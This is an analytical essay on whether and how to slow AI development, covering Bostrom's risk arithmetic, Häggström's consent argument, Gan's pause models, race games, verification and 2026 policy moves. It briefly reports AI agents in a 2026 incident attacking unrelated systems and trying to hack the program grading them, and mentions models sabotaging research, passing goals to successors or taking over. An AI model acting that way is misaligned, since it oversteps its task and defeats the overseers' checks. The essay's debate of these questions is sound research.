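In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom considers almost only people's own well-being, when many also care about what happens after they die. He doubts that the average person would accept a life of 1,000 years if it came with a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of an AI killing everyone in 2030. Critics on LessWrong similarly pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end.

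Even a moderate wish of this kind changes the go/no-go test. Suppose someone values the survival of humanity as much as B extra years of their own life, and humanity would survive without superintelligence. The test becomes

(1 − x) × (1,400 + B) > 40 + B.

The acceptable risk is 91% if B is 100 years, 57% if it is 1,000 and 12% if it is 10,000.

Bostrom replied that he had considered people's concern for their families. Love for children and grandchildren favours a later launch and love for parents and grandparents an earlier one, so the two might roughly cancel out. This is a reasonable answer about families, but nothing comparable offsets the wish for humanity to continue. Bostrom agreed that this wish needed a separate analysis, which he had set aside and might never do.

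Bostrom also said that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct overall, but he thinks it may deserve a place in a "moral parliament", where someone unsure about ethics gives several theories a share of the votes. Häggström finds this kind of caution infuriating. He calls the paper's statement that it covers only existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish reckless conclusions and then disown them, and he holds Bostrom responsible for choosing which analysis to do first. Bostrom conceded on LessWrong that people might well quote the paper without its qualifications, as they had with much of his other work.

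The critics and Bostrom also disagreed about how much people care about future generations. Bostrom argued that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste. One critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. The critic argued that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they otherwise lived happily until they died.

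Surveys give some support to both sides. When Schubert and colleagues asked people in 2019 to compare extinction with a disaster that killed 80% of humanity, most did not think extinction was uniquely bad. Many more thought it was when the researchers told them that humanity would otherwise have a very long and very good future.

Another critic tested Bostrom's arithmetic with a hypothetical treatment that would kill 97% of people immediately and let the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. The average is 42 years, slightly above the present 40, so the go/no-go test favours the treatment. Most people would find this monstrous. Bostrom could reply that a launch gives everyone the same chance, while the treatment might sacrifice some people for others, but his model doesn't make this distinction. He writes that the risk in it can stand for the expected share of people killed. Jones acknowledges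 that his own work has a similar limitation, because it treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people would want to be more cautious about extinction.

### Who may accept the risk

A gamble may be wrong to impose on people even if it is good for them. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who wants to save five minutes by jumping across an opening drawbridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers first, but Häggström argues that AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

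A doctor normally needs the patient's informed consent. Häggström accepts that this rule doesn't work for technologies that affect everyone, since giving each person a veto would end technological progress. He wants democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, he asks for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

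He also warns against assuming that developers can take an acceptable risk repeatedly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI development as a whole, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. If each new model carried its own 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98^35, or about 49%. Voters would therefore need to know whether they were approving a risk once or many times.

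Bostrom answered the complaint about consent by saying that the patient in his surgery example presumably makes the final decision, and an analysis of the risks can inform it. He left open who should decide about AI, and expected the real decision to come from a process that would probably be far from ideal. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it also means that even a correct calculation wouldn't give a company or a government the right to launch.

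Obtaining consent would take time, and the stopping rule gives a rough estimate of the harm from that delay. If the launch risk starts at 50% and shrinks by 20% a year, a few years of public debate would do no harm, because even people who care only about those alive today should wait 7.5 years. If the risk were already down to 5%, each further year would reduce an average person's chance of reaching a successful launch by about 1.4 percentage points. Häggström would still want a vote, because he thinks superintelligence would transform everyone's work and society even if it caused no catastrophe.

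## What extra time would buy in AI, and when to take it

Slowing AI makes a catastrophe less likely only if people use the extra time to improve protections faster than the danger grows. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* assumes they could. Its basic argument is that in some realistic scenarios, AI will kill or disempower all of humanity unless people hold back its development to allow more time for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

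The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives an exact condition. A short pause lowers the total risk if

sA > w.

As in the stopping rule for launching superintelligence, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, s is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and w is the hazard of waiting. Suppose A is 0.5 and w is 0.005 a month. If research reduces A by 5% a month, a one-month pause removes 0.025 of hazard and adds 0.005. If research reduces A by only 0.5% a month, the pause removes 0.0025, which is less than it adds, so it makes the world less safe.

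All three quantities change as AI advances, so the timing of a pause matters. Researchers may learn faster from more capable systems, which is a reason to wait until those systems exist. But by then people will already have faced some of the danger that research could have prevented, and the systems in use during the pause will be more dangerous.

### Bostrom's phases of safety progress

Bostrom expects safety research to progress at a moderate pace until AI of roughly human ability exists, because researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the real system, they can run it in confinement, look for ways it fails and use it to help with the research. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". Progress then slows as they run out of easier problems.

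In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system is ready today. The last column below shows how a 50% risk would change at his assumed rates.

| Phase after the system is ready | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end of the phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast progress | 3.6 months | 70% | 35% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Ordinary progress | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Slow progress | No end | 2% | 17% after ten years |

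The risk nearly halves in the first 16 months, but falls only another six percentage points over the next five years. For people alive today, the best pause in this scenario is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more. Many of these pauses end exactly when a phase ends, because the slower progress that follows doesn't make up for the deaths from ordinary causes in the meantime.

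Bostrom also considers what happens if people can choose how soon the system arrives. In one case, the system would normally take ten years, and safety research would remove 5% of the risk each year until then. Whether the risk today is 20% or 50%, he finds that the best policy is to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, because people would die during an earlier delay while safety research made only slow progress.

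This advice depends on counting only people who exist now. If we count future generations and put other existential risks at 0.1% a year, the pause should continue under the stopping rule until the launch risk falls to just under 5%. At the rates in the table, that takes nearly 80 years. The short pause also depends on the system being harmless while researchers study it. Bostrom acknowledges that systems close to human ability might spread biological weapons or provoke a war. If the death rate doubled during the pause, the best pause for a starting risk of 80% would fall from 6.3 years to 2.6.

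Another advantage of a late pause is that researchers can test the system itself. In another model, Bostrom supposes that the initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth, and the chance of failing equals the risk at that moment. The first test comes after about two months, when the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers that estimate to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. This works only if whoever controls the launch is willing to act on a bad result.

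### Was 2023 too early?

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, makes a similar argument about the recent past in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks proposals to pause AI made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" Models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

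He now considers current models an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes that if slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities, and they used it for alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk.

Two developments in 2026 persuaded Amodei that the extra time was needed. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wants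 to slow progress, not halt it, so that companies have enough time to make their models safe and outsiders have enough time to check them.

People who wanted to stop earlier had uses in mind for the time. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It proposed using the pause to write shared safety rules, arrange outside audits and help governments set up regulators. This work takes years of negotiation and can be done without a model that can deceive anyone.

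A more radical use for the time, which Bostrom attributes to Yudkowsky and Soares, is to create a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the world through the transition. Those people would have to be born and grow up first, so a pause of a year or two just before superintelligence would be too short.

Amodei's comparison with bacteria also goes too far. Before 2023, researchers had already learned to train models on human ratings of their answers, and companies kept using the method with much stronger systems, so early research can be useful later. His argument is more convincing as a claim that researchers learn more from a year of work on today's models than they did from a year of work before 2023.

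Even if that is true, a late pause may never happen. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives reasons for starting early. A government that plans to wait until AI can do all of a company's software engineering might change its mind, or might recognise that stage only after AI has passed more dangerous ones. An early slowdown would also set a precedent and give officials practice. If a late month of pause is worth three times as much as an early one but has only a 25% chance of happening, the early month is worth more on average.

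Bostrom points out that an early pause can also make a later one less likely. If the early pause seems to achieve nothing, people may conclude that pausing is pointless and refuse to do it again when it would help. A slowdown before the Automated Coder stage might also add most of its time to the safer period before that stage and less to the dangerous period after it.

The members of the AI Futures Project disagree about how much of this applies now. Their median forecasts for the Automated Coder range from 2027 to 2030, and they are confident that aggressive slowing will be worthwhile by then. Some think it would clearly be good today, while others think it would be neutral or only slightly good. They all want the government to try out moderate measures immediately.

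### Four ways to slow the leading companies

The group proposes four measures for the United States, which differ in what they restrict.

- A temporary pause on improving the most advanced models, including those a company keeps for itself. All computing power would go to serving customers with existing models.
- Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for making AI more capable.
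- A rule that companies may use AI in their own AI research only if they finished training it at least nine months earlier.
- A limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, with outside assessors estimating the risk.

It presents the pause as a stopgap because a pause is the simplest measure to impose. After that, a government would choose either the minimum shares or the nine-month rule, and eventually move to the risk limit.

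Minimum safety shares are hard to define because much research makes AI both safer and more capable. The group would make companies publish nearly all the results and code from their safety share, so a company that used it to improve its products would be paying for work its competitors could use. But companies might keep their best methods out of research they had to publish, making the safety work less relevant to their real systems. The group would therefore start with a share of about 5% and raise it if the results were good.

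The nine-month rule has the advantage of slowing AI most when AI is improving fastest. It also delays the moment when a model can sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

The AI Futures Project prefers the risk limit if governments can make it work. A fixed share of computing power gains most of its extra time while AI is still fairly weak. The group cares more about extra time later, when haste is more dangerous and AI can help more with alignment. A risk limit would also reward other precautions. For example, if a company caught a model trying to pass its own goals to its successor, it could lower its assessed risk by withdrawing the model. But the assessors would have to make subjective judgments under heavy pressure from companies. A risk of 1% a month is also very high by ordinary standards. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic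 failure per flight hour.

To illustrate the risk limit, the group supposes that AI would take 18 months to go from the Automated Coder to beating top human experts at nearly every mental task. It estimates a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover on that path, and thinks a risk limit might reduce this to about 40%. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Gan builds a model on these figures.

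### A ceiling on risk and a deadline on delay

Gan asks whether a government could promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a deadline, under which AI may reach each level of ability at most 12 months later than it would at full speed. The deadline represents the lead over a foreign rival, which the model otherwise leaves out.

The computing power of Gan's company doubles every six months. At full speed, the company devotes 45% of it to customers, 50% to capability research (which makes AI more powerful) and 5% to safety research. Four times as much computing power makes capability research twice as fast. AI also speeds up this research, so that by the end of the 18 months the research is ten times as fast for the same computing power. The AI's ability therefore rises slowly for over a year, then covers the upper half of its range in the last three months.

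Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. If v is the speed at which ability rises, the monthly hazard is

(h + kv) × exp(−S).

The state risk from operating the current model is h, and the transition risk from each unit of added ability is k. Both generally increase as AI becomes more capable. Since exp(−S) multiplies both, adding 0.69 to S halves the total hazard. Knowledge gained from a weak model continues to reduce the risk from every stronger model.

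In Gan's model, a month of safety research with 5% of the computing power removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Using all of the computing power makes the research only 2.7 times as fast, because Gan assumes diminishing returns.

The ceiling is a hazard of 0.049 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state risk of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. Safety research must raise S to at least ln 57, or about 4.05. Even with all the computing power, S grows by 0.236 a month, so this takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12. If safety research were less than 57% (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

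That calculation leaves no computing power for improving AI, so a real policy needs safety research to be more productive. Gan proposes "learn-then-replay", in which the company stops improving its AI for the first 12 months and puts all its computing power into safety. It then follows the original 18-month path, a year late. At each point on that path, it has four times as much computing power as it had originally, so the research that used to take 50% of its computing power now takes only 12.5%. The other 87.5% continues to go to safety.

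Both promises hold under this policy if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At exactly 69%, S reaches 1.96 in the year of learning and gains another 2.78 during the replay. The total, 4.74, is more than 4.05 because the replay also has to cover the transition risk of the last steps.

The company can give customers more by learning for a shorter time or by spending less on safety during the replay.

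| Policy | Productivity needed to keep both promises | Chance of catastrophe | Value of services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling | 75% at the assumed productivity | None |
| 12 months of learning, then all spare computing power to safety | 69% of the assumed level | 8% at that minimum, 2% at the assumed level | 13% |
| 12 months of learning, then 5% to safety | 108% | 9% at the assumed level, with the ceiling broken | 4.7% |
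| 7.5 months of learning, then 40% to safety | 100% | 8% | 4.1% |

The 75% and 8% figures assume different levels of productivity in safety research. If anything, comparing them understates the benefit of slowing down, because less productive safety research would make developing AI at full speed even more dangerous.

The 13% loss looks small mainly because AI services become much more valuable later in the five years. Customers would receive nothing for the first 30 months, and few companies could survive that without outside money. The version with 7.5 months of learning still loses about half the value of services over the first two years, and it is safe enough only if the assumed productivity is right. The more expensive version leaves a margin for error.

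Slowing down can backfire if safety research achieves nothing. Gan tests minimum shares of computing power and a rule requiring older models for research, each set to cause a year's delay. If safety research were useless, the minimum shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and the rule would raise it by 16.8, because the world would spend longer with each dangerous model and gain no protection.

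A 12-month pause at the very beginning would still lower the risk by nearly five points, even if the research done during it were useless, because the company would resume with more computing power and pass through the later, more dangerous stages faster. This assumes that faster progress doesn't make each step riskier, which people who worry about a compute overhang would dispute.

### Early and late pauses in Gan's model

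In Gan's scenario, the best time to pause is the first month. At that point s is 0.086, A is 1.39 and w is 0.002, so a one-month pause removes about 0.12 from the cumulative hazard. By month 16, about two thirds of the hazard is still ahead, but running the current model has become so dangerous that a pause would increase the total risk.

Gan then allows for later models making safety research more productive, and for old safety knowledge becoming less useful as AI changes. The pause in the table lasts 12 months, during which the computing power used for capability research goes to safety research instead. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75% in every row.

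| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting to pause helps noticeably only when research becomes more productive and early knowledge loses much of its value. Even then, it lowers the risk by only three points. A government unsure it would recognise the right month would lose little by pausing at the start.

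The apparent conflict with Bostrom comes from different assumptions about what happens during a late pause. In his main model, people face only their ordinary chance of dying while researchers study the finished system. In Gan's scenario, the AI itself remains dangerous, and by the end of the full-speed path the hazard is 1.2 a month, enough for a 70% chance of catastrophe within a month. Bostrom also expects a much larger jump in the productivity of research. When the system becomes available, research starts reducing the risk 11 to 23 times as fast, though only for 3.6 months.

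Whether to pause early or late therefore depends partly on whether researchers can confine an advanced system securely. If they can, a late pause lets them study the best material at little risk. Otherwise, they need to learn most of what they must know before they build the system.

### How productive safety research is

The figures for s in these models are judgments. Gan writes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe. He derives the 8.3% from the AI Futures Project's guess that a risk limit would lower the danger from 75% to 40%. To do this, he treats the limit as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual rate, and calculates how much the research would have to achieve each month to produce that drop.

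If we instead guessed that the limit would lower the danger only to 60%, the same method would give 3.6% a month, less than half as much. A government that can't rule out productivity at half the assumed level can't promise to meet both this ceiling and this deadline.

The starting figure of 75% matters less for whether the promises are compatible. Gan sets the ceiling in proportion to the danger, so a lower starting figure would leave the required productivity unchanged. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% to 10% for the danger from AI, and forecasters in the group Samotsvety put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. Starting from figures like these would make the policy less worthwhile, though, because customers would give up just as much to avoid a smaller risk.

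Bostrom's rates are much less favourable to Gan's policy. Gan assumes a fall of 8.3% a month, or 64% a year, for as long as the research continues. Bostrom assumes a similar rate for less than four months, and then 25% a year. A steady 25% a year would be only about 28% of Gan's assumed productivity, far below the 57% that any policy would need. Gan's low risk therefore requires something close to Bostrom's faster early rate to last for years.

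AI might make this possible by doing much of the safety research itself. Amodei and the AI Futures Project both expect more capable models to make alignment research more productive, but neither gives a measured rate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that AI may speed up capability research more. Gan's main scenario already includes such an imbalance, since by the end AI has made capability research ten times as fast but safety research no more productive.

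The imbalance affects some ways of slowing AI much more than others. Gan compares two of the AI Futures Project's measures, each set to cause a one-year delay, and adjusts the hazards so that proceeding at full speed always carries a 75% risk.

| Productivity of safety research | Effect of minimum shares on risk | Effect of a risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| Half the assumed level throughout | Down 35 points | Up 21 points |
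| Assumed level | Down 59 points | Down 11 points |
| Assumed level at first, tripling by the end | Down 63 points | Down 65 points |

The risk limit, which the AI Futures Project considers the best of its options, works best only if safety research speeds up along with AI. Minimum shares work fairly well in all three cases because they move computing power into safety from the start. In Gan's simple version of the risk limit, the company slows down only when it reaches the limit. A company that prepared earlier would do better, as learn-then-replay shows. But a government would have to make sure companies prepared, and the AI Futures Project itself worries that monthly limits would give them too little reason to invest in long-term safety research.

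To measure the productivity of safety research, researchers could give teams the same AI tools and compare how much faster they finish safety tasks and capability tasks. Counts of papers or completed experiments don't show how much safety has improved, so researchers would also have to estimate how far the results reduce the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. They could partly do this by testing whether a method developed on one model still works on a much stronger one, since Gan's policy depends on early knowledge remaining useful. The AI Futures Project recommends a trial that devotes between 5% and 20% of computing power to safety and publishes the results. This would let outsiders make such comparisons before a government had to decide on a longer slowdown.

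## Whether a slowdown of AI would hold

A slowdown gives safety researchers more time only if it lasts. More than 30,000 people, including the leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed a March 2023 open letter asking for a pause, but no leading laboratory paused. Even a government-imposed slowdown could fail if rival companies or countries took over the work, or if participants cheated undetected. If AI advanced suddenly when the limits ended, the world might be less safe than if progress had been steady.

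People raised all these worries in a debate on the EA Forum in September 2023. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would probably backfire because safety researchers would have no new models to study, work would move to less careful countries, and computing power would pile up. Barnett made the argument about police states in the same debate.

Some readers wanted laboratories to test each new model and stop only if they found dangerous abilities. One reader replied that this was just a later pause, planned without knowing where the danger begins. Governments, companies and the public need time to agree, so if they start only after a bad test result, they may start too late. Another reader answered that each test gives a clearer idea of where the danger begins, and that a bad result might persuade lawmakers who would otherwise never agree.

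### Rivals who carry on

The most common argument against slowing down is that somebody else would build the same systems anyway. When AI executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, President Trump refused. He said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*).

Companies can be trapped in a race they would all prefer to avoid. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while competing to build AI that matches people across nearly all mental work. If more companies share the same total resources, they put more into speed, so the AI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a certain market size, companies keep racing even though each company expects building the AI to leave it worse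 off. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public competitor can improve the outcome in some versions of the model.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, accepts that such traps exist but denies that AI must be one. She starts with an ordinary arms race between two players. Building uses up 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other, so building is better whatever the other does. She then adds a 50% chance that building destroys everything, in which case each player loses 10 units. The table shows one player's average result.

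| | The other builds | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each player now does best by copying the other, so if both are building or both are holding back, neither gains by changing course alone.

With these payoffs, building is always the better choice if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and holding back is always better if it is above 90%. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the lower threshold falls to about 8%. AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are close to that, at 5% to 10%. So whether two governments are in a true arms race depends on how dangerous they think AI is and how much worse they consider extinction than defeat, though a president who thinks the danger is tiny will race in any version of the game.

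Grace also models a case that seems to favour racing, and finds that the careful side should still put everything into safety and let the rival win. In this case, the rival spends everything on speed, is somewhat more likely to make bad use of a victory, and gets only half the benefit of the other side's safety research. The risk of doom from unsafe AI is just 7%. The careful side's research gets the rival halfway to full safety, which is worth more than a 50% chance of winning with an unsafe system. Grace calls her models flawed and claims only that the case for racing is far from obvious. The result also assumes that the rival would use the research, which a hostile government might not.

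A country with a lead can slow down for a while without any agreement. Bostrom considers this one of the more attractive kinds of pause because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that whoever leads now is a few months ahead. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have American companies resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

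Amodei would rather lengthen America's lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei backs three export-control measures, called Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. These could give American companies more room to slow down but could also make an agreement with China harder to reach. China's foreign ministry had already dismissed the September calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", and Beijing said they came from a "Cold War playbook".

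Grace points out that if the United States is holding off on regulating AI only because it fears losing a race to China, then China could propose that both countries slow down and expect the United States to agree. Each side would still need to know that the other was keeping its word.

### What inspectors could and could not see

Training an advanced AI model takes many specialised chips, which few companies can make. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, 100,000 of them would use more electricity than 100,000 American homes. A data centre of that size shows up in satellite photographs and in the records of power companies. This makes AI much easier to monitor than the germ weapons the Soviet Union developed in secret.

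Ord told Wiblin that people give up on verification too quickly, often after less than a day's thought. One proposal is to build chips that report their location and shut down if someone blocks the signal. Inspectors could also visit data centres, or two countries could destroy equal amounts of computing power. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had to prove to each other that they were getting rid of bombers. According to Ord, they sawed the planes in half and pulled the halves apart on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could photograph them. He thinks nobody could have agreed to this at first, because it meant destroying expensive weapons they already had.

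A short pause might need less equipment. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that the biggest data centres were idle.

Hidden chips are an obvious gap in any limit enforced by counting chips. Nobody knows exactly how many have been smuggled into China. Suppose a country conceals 5% of its computing power. A training run that would take all of its chips three months would take the hidden ones five years. But if better algorithms halve the computing needed every nine months, as one estimate for image recognition suggests, then after a little over three years the hidden chips could do the same job in three months. Counting chips can therefore slow cheating, but over a longer period it must be combined with some restraint on algorithms, which inspectors can't physically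 observe.

Even an inspector who finds every chip may not know what the chips are used for, because the same data centre can serve customers, test safety methods or train a more powerful model. Outsiders would find it almost impossible to check whether a company is following a rule about how it uses its newest model in its own research.

This is why Amodei calls outside evaluators working inside AI companies the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. The evaluators, from organisations such as the testing group METR, would have about the same access as employees and could examine both how companies train their models and the finished products. Banking regulators also sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Evaluators could reassure American companies about one another, but the Chinese government would have little reason to trust Americans working inside an American company. To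 reassure each other, the two countries would probably each have to admit evaluators chosen by the other, which would put trade and military secrets at risk.

### When the limits end

A pause on training large models doesn't stop engineers from making better chips or mathematicians from finding better algorithms. When the pause ends, companies could use all these improvements at once. Some people think this buildup, called a compute overhang, would make the end of a pause more dangerous than steady progress.

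The size of the jump after a pause depends on what continues during it. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, a company with the same budget could afford four times as much after a five-year pause. If algorithms also became twice as efficient every nine months, its training runs would have about 400 times as much effective computing power. After a one-year pause, the increase would be only 3.3 times. Steady progress would have brought the world to the same level, but through a series of weaker systems that people could learn from. Gan finds that extra computing power after a pause lowers the risk, but assumes that haste itself adds no danger.

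Ord proposes extending the limits to the handful of companies that make crucial chipmaking equipment, so that less computing power builds up. He also thinks a long stop might discourage investors from paying for chips in the hope of using them later. Governments could also lift the limits in stages. If they let companies double the size of their training runs every three months, a 400-fold increase would take a little over two years. These measures wouldn't remove the overhang from better algorithms, though a ban would probably slow work on those too.

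Pausing AI development for too long could make the risk unmanageable. In Bostrom's extreme case, the pause lasts until anyone can run a dangerous model on an ordinary computer, so controlling large data centres would no longer prevent people from running one.

Ord prefers a moratorium on superintelligence to a pause because he wants work to resume only if society finds a compelling case for it. He thinks humanity has not yet shown that it can build superintelligence safely, or that anyone has the legitimacy to do so. He accepts that a moratorium could provoke a backlash, or leave many companies just below the forbidden level, ready to race as soon as it ended. But it could also become normal and easier to maintain.

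He expects an agreement between the United States and China to become more plausible over time because, if AI improves gradually, increasingly capable systems will make its dangers visible. People who dismiss such an agreement assume that the dangers will remain abstract and disputed. He also doubts that either country could safely use superintelligence to disarm the other, which weakens the reason to race. The first argument is less helpful if AI improves suddenly, since governments might not see the danger until it was too late to negotiate.

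Bostrom fears the opposite mistake, that a temporary stop will never end. He compares the people in charge to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. Whoever is in charge at any given time might also be fairly young and healthy, and so have little personal reason to hurry. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but would be less likely to do so if one government or international body controlled when the stop ended.

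Whether it is worse to resume AI development too early or too late depends largely on whose interests count, since a few extra decades of waiting would matter much more to people alive today than to future generations.

### Bostrom's list of backfires

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AI. They fall into five groups by cause.

- Poor timing: an early pause makes people less willing to pause again, or people ignore the warnings, no catastrophe follows and nobody listens the next time.
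- Badly designed rules: companies fill in forms instead of reducing real risks, or an exemption for national security moves AI into the military, where there is less openness and perhaps less competent safety work.
- Rivalry and evasion: work moves underground or to less cooperative countries, the campaign alerts governments to AI's strategic importance, or countries cheat on an agreement and accuse one another of cheating.
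- Political and economic reactions: some campaigners turn to violence, the dispute becomes too polarised for sensible policy, AI companies close ranks and sideline safety researchers, or a recession makes people see the world as a fight over limited resources.
- The length of the pause: existing AI and other dangers continue to threaten people whom better AI might have protected, an overhang builds up, enforcement grows into a system of totalitarian control, or the pause becomes permanent.

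A strict worldwide ban on AI would leave rivals nowhere to continue developing it, but for the same reason it could last forever. A looser ban would let the least cooperative countries carry on. Bostrom thinks officials who impose a ban for practical reasons are more likely to lift it than politicians brought to power by a mass movement against AI.

Bostrom calls these dangers "many and quite plausible" but gives no probabilities, so his list can't show that a pause would do more harm than good. Several of the dangers could also arise without a pause. For example, by 2026 the American and Chinese governments were already treating AI as a strategic contest. A failed campaign for a pause could also do good. Bostrom mentions that it might bring more money for safety research, as an acceptable alternative to stopping.

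### What companies and governments did in 2026

By early December 2026, many powerful people had called for slower AI development, but no group of companies or countries had agreed on a limit to its speed.

| Status | Measures |
|---|---|
| Agreed | A voluntary accord between President Trump and six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight |
| Started or promised by Anthropic alone | Outside evaluators within the company, a 14-day wait before new models help improve AI, and a six-week delay to one training run |
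| Under way | Anthropic and OpenAI sharing data on how fast their models improve, and American steps to set up an incident hotline with China |
| Only proposed | A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, government power to block models, shared limits on capability, three federal bills, and any joint limit with China |

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was signed in July by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly to make it common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. In Grace's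 game, such common knowledge could help players switch from racing to holding back. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that the effort would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

On 12 September, Amodei published a three-step plan. AI companies would admit evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He noted that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Within nine hours, all four of the biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), but they did not start slowing down together. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out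 that the companies could have slowed at any time, but that competition, profit and Trump's opposition kept them from doing so. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI said it would hold off for the year while it worked on safety.

The accord followed on 29 September. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* explains that it has no legal force, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Amodei welcomed it for recommending steps similar to his evaluators. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord may help with checking compliance, but it sets no limit on how fast companies can develop AI.

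Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators within companies, and would let the government block dangerous models. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He also announced that Anthropic, which had already begun working with evaluators, would experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier.

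These waits would gain little time. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because delays build up over successive models, but it is still short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's estimates are similar, but they add little independent support because they come from the same project's modelling. He expects the six-week delay to one training run to postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days.

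Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. If the ratio in the 60-day result held for longer waits, gaining even one year would require waiting nearly six months. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström calls the 14-day promise so lame that he can hardly find words for it. Lifland, however, thinks the experiment is good practice for a longer wait.

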